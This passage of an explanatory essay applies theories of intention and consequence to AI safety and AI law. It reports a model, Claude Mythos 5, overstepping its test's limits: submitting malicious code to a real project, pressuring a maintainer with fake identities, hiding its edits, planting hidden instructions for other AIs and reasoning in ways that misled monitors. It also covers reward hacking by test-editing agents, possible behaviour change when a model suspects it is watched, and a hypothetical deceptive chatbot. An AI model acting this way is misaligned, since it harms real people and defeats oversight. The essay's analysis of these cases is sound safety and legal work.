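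A simplified version of their proof shows why 1/p appears. Suppose all outcomes are sorted at random into 1,000 lists. Only one list is attainable, and the designer doesn't know which. The system will choose the highest-scoring outcome on that list. To be confident of a safe result, the designer has to make sure that a safe outcome scores highest on nearly every list, which takes about 1,000 times as much information as doing so for one list.

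How worrying the theorem is depends on the numbers. If V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is not much data for a large company. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single safe outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to describe millions or billions of them. The conclusion that a safe proxy is out of reach depends on these rough guesses.

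The assumption that outcomes have unrelated values is also doubtful, because someone who dislikes one blackout will usually dislike the next. A second theorem therefore lets the designer sort outcomes into groups whose members all have the same value. The formula stays the same, but p now depends on the chance of reaching *any* outcome in a group. Marklund and colleagues expect p to stay tiny because they think similar outcomes are about equally attainable. But if one group contained every future in which the grid works normally, a capable system could nearly always reach some member of it. Then p would be close to 1, and the minimum information needed would fall to a few bits. The theorem would no longer give much reason for alarm, though it wouldn't prove the system safe, since it establishes only how much information is necessary.

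### Limiting capability

In this model, incompetent systems are harmless and extremely competent ones are dangerous. Marklund and colleagues prove that a system in between can be useful, a result they call "Goldilocks' Law". They add a penalty for departing from the policies that looked best before anyone had any information, and use λ for the strength of the pressure to raise the proxy score. If some of those policies really are better than others, then however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and some λ above 0 will give an average result better than V₀.

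For example, suppose the grid agent has 1,000 policies that looked equally good beforehand. Of these, 499 do very little, with a proxy score of 0 and a true value of 0.4. Another 500 maintain the grid carefully, with a proxy score of 1 and a true value of 0.6. The last one loosens the safety thresholds, with a proxy score of 3 and a true value of −1. With the penalty, the chance of each policy is proportional to e^(λ × proxy score).

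| Pressure (λ) | Chance that the agent loosens the thresholds | Average true value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.53 |
| 2 | 8.8% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 97.8% | −0.96 |

The agent becomes more useful with a little pressure but disastrous with a lot. Even at the best setting in the table, the dangerous policy is eleven times as likely as with no pressure. Because Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by the average result, they would count this setting as an improvement, but an operator who mainly wanted to prevent a blackout might prefer to leave the agent switched off. The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find a good value of λ.

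Developers already limit capability in similar ways, by keeping a language model close to its earlier, pretrained version or by stopping training early. Marklund and colleagues would also like designers to keep updating the proxy as they watch what the system does. Their theorem doesn't cover this updating, or most systems in use today, which stop learning before release and don't explicitly maximise any score. Whether they behave as if they were maximising one is an open question.

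### Three ways to change what training rewards

Developers who don't want to limit capability can change what they reward, and their options resemble positions in the philosophical debate.

A consequentialist can say that malice makes an injury worse, and a developer can likewise deduct points when an agent reaches a good result in a bad way. Suppose the coding agent loses 0.5 points whenever a log records that it changed the tests. If the log records half of these changes, rewriting the tests has an expected score of 0.99 − 0.25 = 0.74, which is still higher than that of an honest repair. The honest repair scores higher on average only if the log records more than 58 per cent of the changes.

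The score also has to deduct only for the agent's own tampering. If it counted everybody's tampering equally, the agent would tamper once to stop two other agents from doing so, just as a shared ranking would require Franz to commit one murder to prevent two. The catastrophe theorem still applies to this remedy, because an outcome in that model can be a whole history, including the logs. A score that takes account of how a result arose is therefore still "consequentialist" in the relevant sense, though the designer has more to describe.

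**Forbidding kinds of act.** In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. According to THE Journal, the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept being shut down and to fail a task rather than work around a rule. Under these rules, the coding agent should leave the tests alone and accept a score of 0 if it can't repair the program honestly.

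This rule works like one of Nozick's side constraints, because a higher score can't outweigh it. It also meets Anscombe's requirement that an absolute ban must always be possible to obey, since a model can always fail a task instead of breaking the rule. But a code has no effect until developers find a way to make models follow it. Microsoft hadn't used the draft in training when it was published, and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. If developers then train models on a score for obeying the code, the models could reward hack that score too, by learning to *look* obedient.

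In 2025, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a training method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early step gets credit for later rewards, so a model can learn to prepare a cheat in one step and use it in the next. MONA rewards each step only for its immediate result and for how promising it looks to an overseer.

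In one of the MONA experiments, a model first wrote tests and then a program that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass. Under MONA, the test-writing step got no credit when the program later passed, and the overseer had no reason to approve weak tests.

MONA's overseer can approve a step for its likely consequences, so the method is not deed-centred. It is closer to judging acts by the consequences the overseer can foresee. This gives up some of the appeal of outcome measures, which let a designer reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. Under MONA, an overseer won't approve a brilliant step they don't understand. MONA also doesn't prevent a cheat that takes only one step, and if the overseer is easily impressed, the model will learn to produce steps that impress them.

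### Why following moral rules isn't the same as being safe

In "Deontology and safe artificial intelligence" (2024), the philosopher William D'Alessandro argues that advanced AI systems need not be especially safe if they follow standard versions of deontology, which include rules against harming people. He accepts that deontology looks attractive to developers because it is popular, relatively easy to put into practice and committed to avoiding harm. But he argues that a system can be moral without being safe, and vice versa, and he thinks we should choose safety when the two conflict.

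Several ideas from the philosophical debate support him. Many deontologists allow people to break a rule when enough is at stake, as in the weaker versions of double effect. A powerful system that made the same exception could do terrible things whenever it overestimated the number of people it would save. A system required only to avoid killing could let people die. Some philosophers argue that having children is wrong because it harms them without their consent, and a system that acted on this argument might try to stop us from having children.

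Microsoft's draft avoids some of these problems because it puts human control first and isn't a theory of right and wrong. The drawback is that a model would have to allow itself to be shut down even if it was about to do something good.

Developers can also write a moral theory into a model's training. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote four "constitutions", or sets of principles, for a small language model with 7 billion parameters. The first three were consequentialist, Kantian and virtue-based. Under the fourth, "subordinate", humans should set the model's goals. A larger model used one constitution at a time to criticise and revise answers to harmful requests, such as a question about the best time of day to steal from a shop. The researchers then trained the small model on the revised answers.

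Each "broad" model learned from 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 answers about many types of harm. In "narrow" versions, all 500 answers about harm concerned either harassment or illegal acts. The narrow models still became safer overall, even on types of harm that the researchers had removed from the training data. They also picked up the outlook of their constitutions. For example, the narrow consequentialist model agreed with consequentialist statements significantly more than with deontological ones. However, the constitutions that did best after broad training did not always do best after narrow training.

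A moral theory may therefore influence how a model handles cases that nobody trained it on. But the researchers tested a model's outlook by asking whether it would say a given statement. Agreeing that one must always follow the rules doesn't show that a model will follow them when it can't finish a task any other way.

### What Claude Mythos 5 did in July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, saw this difference in one of its tests. It gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a "capture the flag" challenge, which was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The institute deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

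UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of the challenge with seven models. In 10 of those runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), those 17 occurred in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project on GitHub. It created several fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, into approving the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also sent harmful files to real people and planted hidden instructions for other AI systems to follow.

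### Judging the test by outcome and by deed

The institute's August report said that its investigations had "not evidenced any resulting real-world harm", and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) said in October that there had been none. Someone who judged the incident only by its actual results would find little to criticise apart from wasted time and a clean-up on GitHub.

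This is a poor verdict, and most consequentialists wouldn't give it. The institute said that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the attempt from succeeding. If the maintainer had been in a hurry, malicious code could have reached everyone who used the software, so the expected results were bad even though the actual results were not. Mythos 5 is like the tyrant who dies before he can torture the man he has pulled out of the sea. The difference is that the institute could run the test again, so nobody has to guess what the next attempt would do.

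A theorist who judges the deed itself needs less information, and can reach a verdict without reading any of the model's reasoning. The model submitted harmful code to a stranger's project and used invented people to get it approved, and winning an exercise can't justify that. This verdict depends on the project's maintainer being a real person. If he had been a character in the simulation, attacking him might have been a legitimate solution.

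Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reported that Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty". This is a judgment of the aim as well as the deed, because calling the fake accounts dishonest implies something about their purpose.

### What the evidence shows about aim

There is good evidence that Mythos 5 was trying to deceive the maintainer. When its first attempt met resistance, the model changed its story and considered a new identity, much as Nagel's motorist would twist harder if the child's arm didn't hurt. According to the institute, the model did all this as a means of completing its task. Nobody told it to deceive anyone, and nothing suggests that it wanted to hurt the maintainer for the sake of it.

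It is harder to say whether the model aimed to deceive *a real person*. Mythos 5 repeatedly described the people it was attacking as "personas" in the exercise. If it treated them that way throughout, perhaps it aimed only to fool a fictional character, since the formal definitions of intention use the agent's own variables.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, unconnected person and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue while another AI system simulated the internet, so that nobody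 could get hurt. They also asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would do harm and was outside the exercise, but it went on attacking just as often. With all 16, it kept attacking in all 25 runs.

This is much like Bennett's question about the two bombers, because the researchers changed what the agent had been told and checked whether it changed course. If the attack had depended on good evidence that the maintainer was fictional, removing that evidence should have stopped it. But the model may still have treated the maintainer as fictional while it was working, whatever it said when questioned. It sometimes kept saying he was simulated even after the summary said he was real.

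Mythos 5 gave bad reasons for saying so. The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, and it used them more than any other model they tested. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have one too. Another was that a proper exercise would never require an attack on a real person, so this person couldn't be real. That argument uses the fact that attacking a real maintainer would be wrong as a reason to go ahead. All the bad arguments they found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also names it as one of two alignment problems behind recent incidents, along with a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

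Mythos 5's statements about personas resemble the "little speech" that Anscombe ridiculed, and an overseer who relies on a model's reasoning may believe such statements. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a similar incident in which Anthropic found that one of its monitoring systems would probably not have flagged the attack, because the model's reasoning made it sound acceptable.

The evidence therefore supports a charge of recklessness more strongly than a charge of knowingly attacking a real person. In the rotten-meat cases, Mythos 5 belongs somewhere between Bob, who could easily have noticed the rot, and Carol, who notices it and serves the meat anyway. A consequentialist who counts foreseeable results can condemn the attack without deciding whether Mythos 5 is more like Bob or Carol, but one who counts only foreseen results would have to decide that first.

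In a further test, the researchers kept the 16 additions and inserted a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK". Mythos 5 continued the attack in only 3 of 25 runs. Information about a real victim had made no visible difference, but a direct order stopped most of the attacks. This somewhat supports forbidding certain kinds of act, although a ban that a model breaks 12 per cent of the time isn't much protection against malicious code.

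All of this evidence is limited because the researchers relied on the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, neither of which they could check independently. The results also depended on which question they asked. When they asked whether attacking would harm a real person, six of the seven models in their main comparison often attacked after saying yes. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

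### Models with the same score and different reasons

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated challenges to measure how often eight models would attack an outsider. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code and, when it didn't, the main explanation in its reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
| --- | --- | --- |
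| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have perfect scores. But GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it expected an attack to be difficult, so it might attack if an attack became easy. As Bentham and Mill would have expected, a developer who cares only about results still has good reason to look at why a model behaved well.

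A good reason for a model's behaviour may not be the real one. In only 2 per cent of runs, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. Newer Anthropic models raised it much more often. They may have behaved better because they are better aligned, or because they suspected that someone was watching. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about this. The result for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret for a different reason, because it stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fake.

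### A score for functional intentionality

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose measuring how far an AI system behaves like something with intentions, whether or not it is conscious. Evaluators would give it 0 to 4 points on each of five dimensions:

- purpose, or sticking to a stable objective
- foresight, or anticipating later consequences
- volition, or starting things without a prompt
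- temporal commitment, or persisting over time and after interruptions
- coherence, or choosing steps that fit the goal

The average determines the system's level, from 0 for an average below 1 to 4 for an average of at least 3.6. Chiappetta and Mahari imagine a system that drafts contracts with little supervision and scores about 3.0, which puts it at level 3. They would require a lawyer to approve the important clauses in its contracts. They argue that designers can lower a system's level by giving it less memory, shorter plans or fewer tools, and should do so unless the task justifies the risk.

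Nobody has yet validated the test, and Chiappetta and Mahari admit that systems might behave differently when they are being evaluated. The average score can also hide the most important differences between systems. A system that scores 4 on four dimensions and 0 on foresight averages 3.2. A system that scores 3 on four dimensions and 4 on the fifth has the same average, although the one without foresight may be far more dangerous. Evaluators would need to look at the separate scores, which Chiappetta and Mahari also recommend when deciding what to restrict.

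The test doesn't measure what a system aims at. The terror bomber and the tactical bomber would get the same score, because both plan carefully and pursue a stable goal. An evaluator could use the test to decide how closely to watch a system like Mythos 5, but not to find out whether it meant to deceive a real person.

### How language models judge other people's intentions

Researchers have also asked language models to judge the intentions of others. In "Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models" (2024), Jan-Philipp Fränken and colleagues generated moral dilemmas that varied whether a harm was a necessary means or a side effect, then compared people's answers with those of GPT-4 and Claude 2. Both people and models judged harm used as a means to be less permissible and more intentional than harm as a side effect. They also judged avoidable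 harm more severely than harm that would have happened anyway.

An earlier study, "MoCa" (2023), by Allen Nie and colleagues, used stories from published experiments on moral and causal judgment. Newer models agreed with people more often than older ones did, but the models weighted the details of the stories quite differently from people. A model can therefore reach the same verdict as most people while giving different weight to the features of a case, and it may disagree with them when features that usually occur together do not. Both studies used models that are now several generations old, so their exact results may not hold for current ones.

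A model's agreement with human judgments doesn't prove that it has learned a correct principle. Language models learn from what people write, so we would expect them to repeat those judgments whether or not the doctrine of double effect is true.

Developers also can't assume that a model with sensible views about other people's conduct will apply them to its own. Mythos 5 attacked the maintainer in the middle of a difficult task, even though it could say that doing so would harm a real person.

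## Legal tests of intent and effect for automated decisions

When an AI system harms people, a court may have to decide who is liable without knowing what the system's aim was, or whether it had one. Legislators can avoid that question by making liability depend on the system's effects, or they can require proof that somebody intended the harm. The European Union, Texas and Colorado differ in their approach.

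Suppose a warehouse company uses a model to screen job applicants. Its developers tuned it only to predict who will still work there after a year. People with long commutes tend to leave sooner, and members of one ethnic group tend to live further from the warehouse. The model therefore rejects 60 per cent of that group and 30 per cent of everyone else, although nobody intended this.

In law, a practice has a *disparate impact* when it applies the same rule to everyone but burdens one group more than others. The US Supreme Court accepted claims of this kind in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a case about a company that required high-school diplomas for jobs people could do without them. An employer can defend such a requirement by showing that it relates to the job.

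When a model rejects one group at twice the rate of another, the difference in their acceptance rates can be small or large. If it rejects 10 per cent of one group and 5 per cent of the other, it accepts 90 and 95 per cent. If it rejects 90 and 45 per cent, it accepts 10 and 55 per cent. A legislator who wants to judge effects still has to decide whether to compare rejection rates or acceptance rates.

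### The EU's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that influence people through subliminal, deceptive or "purposefully manipulative" techniques. The ban applies only if the technique has "the objective, or the effect" of seriously distorting what people do. The technique must also impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The EU revised the Act in July 2026 but left the wording of Article 5(1)(a) unchanged, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

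The word "purposefully" does not require a human purpose, according to the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. The ban can apply to a system that learned to manipulate people from examples in its training data, or because manipulation earned it better ratings, even if no human wanted this. The guidelines make an exception for "merely incidental" manipulation if the company has taken suitable precautions against any reasonably likely significant harm. This is rather like double effect with Walzer's requirement that people try to reduce the harm they cause as a side effect. But regulators would have to tell a system's means from its side effects, which is hard even with a human bomber.

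The ban doesn't cover the hiring model, which ranks applicants without influencing their decisions. It might cover a chatbot that the same company trained to stop workers from resigning. Suppose the chatbot learned to falsely tell workers that they would lose their pensions if they left, and some of them turned down much better jobs. The ban could apply even if nobody at the company planned the lie, because the lie's effect is enough.

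Other EU rules are more relevant to hiring. Equality directives forbid indirect discrimination, the EU's counterpart to disparate impact, unless the employer can justify it. The AI Act also regulates "high-risk" systems, including those used in employment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that developers of such systems must look for and correct biases that could lead to illegal discrimination. These duties won't apply to hiring systems until 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

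### Intent to discriminate in Texas

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. The chapter containing its prohibitions, the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate against a protected class". Under the same chapter, a disparate impact is "not sufficient by itself to demonstrate an intent to discriminate". A broader earlier bill, the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, defined algorithmic discrimination to include any "unlawful differential treatment or impact".

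On the facts so far, the warehouse company hasn't broken the Texas act. The words "by itself" allow the state to use the difference in rejection rates alongside other evidence, such as an email from a manager who chose commuting distance *because* it would keep one group out, but there is no such email here.

Suppose a manager discovers the disparity and keeps using the model because it reduces staff turnover. The manager foresees the harm but doesn't aim at it. The chapter doesn't define intent, so a court would have to decide whether foreseeing the harm counts as intent. *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979) was a constitutional case about a hiring preference for veterans that mostly excluded women. The US Supreme Court held that discriminatory purpose means acting "because of" a bad effect, not merely "in spite of" it. If Texas courts read the act the same way, the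 manager would not violate it.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act. After a complaint, the attorney general can demand a description of the system's purpose, its training data, its known limitations and the measures the company uses to evaluate it. In our example, these documents would show that the company measured only retention, which would help its defence. A company has 60 days to correct a violation before the state can sue. If it corrects the violation and documents the change, it avoids a penalty even if it did intend to discriminate. The maximum penalty for a violation that can't be corrected is $200,000. A company that breaks the EU's ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

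Under the act, a company that discovers its own violation through testing has a defence, so companies have less reason to avoid looking for problems.

Employment lawyers Ackie, Flores and colleagues note in *Texas Joins the Fray and Enacts AI Legislation* (2025) that the Texas act rules out disparate impact as a theory of discrimination "under the Act". Rejected applicants may still have claims under other laws.

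### What happened to Colorado's law

Colorado passed its first AI law in May 2024. It would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against "algorithmic discrimination", which included unlawful impact as well as unlawful treatment. The warehouse company could have broken the law without intending to discriminate, by failing to check for a disparity it should have foreseen.

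That law never took effect. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026. On 14 May, the governor signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which drops the concept of algorithmic discrimination. The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, warned that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it, but in late November Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave 1 January as the starting date.

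Under the new law, the warehouse company must tell applicants that it uses the model. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it must describe the model's part in the decision and explain how to request more information. Rejected applicants can correct inaccurate personal data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, as far as this is commercially reasonable. None of this requires the company to publish its rejection rates. An applicant could learn that the model had used her address, and confirm that the address was correct, without learning that the model rejected her ethnic group twice as often.

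She could still sue for discrimination under other laws. The new law confirms that developers and users of AI systems may be liable under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws, and divides fault between them according to their responsibility. It also provides that using an automated system "does not excuse, justify, or provide a defense to any obligation or liability". The older laws still determine whether an unintended disparity is illegal.

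| Rule | What it tests | Result for the hiring model | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU, Article 5(1)(a) | harmful manipulation, by objective or effect | not covered | in force |
| Texas | intent to discriminate | no violation without proof of intent | in effect since 1 January 2026 |
| Colorado, 2024 | reasonable care against unlawful treatment or impact | possible violation | repealed before taking effect |
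| Colorado, 2026 | notice, explanation and human review | company must inform applicants; older laws determine liability for discrimination | due to apply from 1 January 2027 |

### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin argue that legislators shouldn't make liability for AI depend on a system's intentions. They think current AI programs don't have intentions the way people do. If a law punishes only intentional harm, a company could escape liability by giving a person's job to a program. They therefore want to judge AI by objective standards, which don't depend on anyone's actual state of mind.

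The law already has two ways to hold people liable without showing that they wanted to cause harm. It sometimes ascribes an intention, as when tort law treats people who knew that a result was substantially certain as if they had wanted it. It also holds people to a standard of behaviour, as when a driver is liable for failing to drive as a reasonable person would. Ayres and Balkin would use both for AI. They propose that courts, where necessary, presume that AI programs "intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions". Where a human would be liable only for acting purposely, knowingly or recklessly, they argue that the people who design and use AI should have to take reasonable care.

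Liability always falls on people and companies. Ayres and Balkin compare a company that uses AI to an employer, which is responsible for what its employees do on its behalf and can also be at fault for training or supervising them badly.

In one of Ayres and Balkin's examples, someone asks a language model to list a person's crimes and the model invents some. A public figure in the US who sues for defamation normally has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. It makes no sense to look for malice in the model, so Ayres and Balkin would treat it as a possibly defective product and consider whether its designers took reasonable precautions. A person who writes a prompt to get defamatory material about a public figure, true or not, would count as acting with malice.

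Ayres and Balkin also explain why the law usually takes states of mind into account. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court required prosecutors in threat cases to show that the speaker had some awareness that the words were threatening. Without that requirement, people might avoid lawful speech for fear of being wrongly prosecuted. Ayres and Balkin argue that AI programs have no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence.

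This argument is less convincing about the companies. A developer worried about defamation suits may train its model to refuse accurate questions about a politician's criminal record, and human users would lose that information. Ayres and Balkin reply that we don't protect a malicious newspaper just because its readers want the story. But a developer who takes reasonable care isn't malicious, so a better protection against excessive caution is the limit Ayres and Balkin themselves put on liability, which requires designers to reduce the risk of defamation only to a reasonable extent.

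Applied to hiring, their approach would make the warehouse company's liability depend on whether it should have tested the model's rejection rates. Comparing two groups' rates takes little effort, so a company that never did it would have a weak defence.

Their presumption covers foreseeable consequences, so it goes further than Sidgwick's thesis, which covers only *foreseen* ones. Under their presumption, the company couldn't use the excuse Anscombe's perjurer gives, that it hadn't foreseen the result.

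### Whether fraud needs an intention

A critic can object that some wrongs, such as fraud, cannot be defined without intention. Suppose two dealers each sell a car and tell the buyer it has new brakes. Both cars have old brakes, and each buyer loses $800. One dealer trusted a mechanic's forged receipt, while the other knew the brakes were old. Only the second committed fraud. A law that made both dealers pay might compensate the buyers fairly, but it would not distinguish a cheat from someone who had also been deceived.

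Ayres and Balkin can answer part of this objection. They would keep applying ordinary rules to human intentions, and a dealer who tells a chatbot to lie about the brakes intends to deceive. The harder case is a chatbot that learns to lie because lies sell cars, without anyone at the dealership wanting this. Ayres and Balkin cite a 2023 US Senate bill on a similar problem in securities law. It would have removed the requirement to prove a guilty state of mind and made people liable for violations involving AI unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent them.

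That would protect buyers, but it would replace fraud with a duty to prevent deception. Such a duty seems right for compensation and most fines, but it would be wrong to imprison a careful dealer as a fraudster for a deception only the chatbot aimed at.

*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues for keeping intention in the law of AI. It cites experiments in which AI agents kept pursuing goals and developed new strategies, and it proposes a list of factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the paper separates this question from whether the system is a legal person. A court could attribute deception by a dealership's chatbot to the dealership without giving the chatbot any rights.

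Their proposal fits the evidence about Mythos 5 better than a general claim that AI programs lack intentions. Ayres and Balkin made that claim only about the programs of 2024. But to apply the proposal, courts would need a reliable way to identify a system's aims, and scores for functional intentionality don't provide one.

### Where the moral theories stop fitting

The Texas rule is the closest to the intention-centred view. If judges read "intent" as the Supreme Court did in *Feeney*, the rule would also distinguish intended harm from foreseen harm. But double effect requires a serious enough reason for a foreseen harm, which the Texas ban on discrimination doesn't. Suppose the warehouse company could reduce the rejection rate for the disadvantaged group from 60 to 35 per cent by ignoring commuting distance, and its predictions would become only 1 per cent less accurate. A defender of double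 effect would condemn the company for knowingly refusing to make the change, but the refusal might be legal under the Texas act.

The 2024 Colorado law looks more like a consequentialism that judges foreseeable results. But a classic utilitarian would add up everyone's gains and losses, and might approve of the hiring model if it put enough people in jobs they wanted to keep. In a disparate-impact case, the court instead considers whether the employer has a good enough reason to burden this particular group, which is closer to Scanlon's idea of justification. Scanlon also thinks discrimination can be wrong partly because it expresses contempt, which an unintended disparity need not do.

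The EU's ban partly resembles the deed-centred view, because it covers particular ways of treating people. The European Commission writes of preventing systems that "reduce individuals to mere tools", which sounds like Korsgaard. But Article 5(1)(a) would allow a manipulative lie that did no harm, which Korsgaard would condemn.

These mismatches are partly deliberate, because legislators also have to consider what they can prevent and prove. In July 2026, the EU added bans, which have applied since 2 December, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks these bans by releasing a system whose "intended purpose" is to produce such material, or by releasing one without adequate safeguards when such material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". A user breaks them only by using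 the system for that purpose. The difference makes practical sense because a provider can test and filter a system before release, while a user who gets such an image by accident could have done little to prevent it.

The difficulty of proving intent can also be a reason to prefer a test of effects, even for someone who thinks that only intended discrimination is wrong. Suppose 100 companies use hiring models with large disparities, and ten of them wanted that result. If investigators can prove intent in only two cases, a rule like the one in Texas misses the other eight. A rule about effects reaches all ten, but it also requires the 90 companies that meant no harm to justify their models or change them. Whether that is fair depends on how much the justification costs and what happens to companies that can't provide one. Changing a model is a much smaller burden than being punished for discrimination.

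Officials can also consider intent when they decide which cases to pursue. Under Colorado's new law, the attorney general normally has to give a company 60 days to correct a violation if correction is possible, but not if the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, reports that the attorney general plans to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw objects that this promise isn't binding and doesn't define an intentional violation. The attorney general may therefore at first treat a company that forgets to send its notices very differently from one that decides not to, although the law requires the same notices from both.
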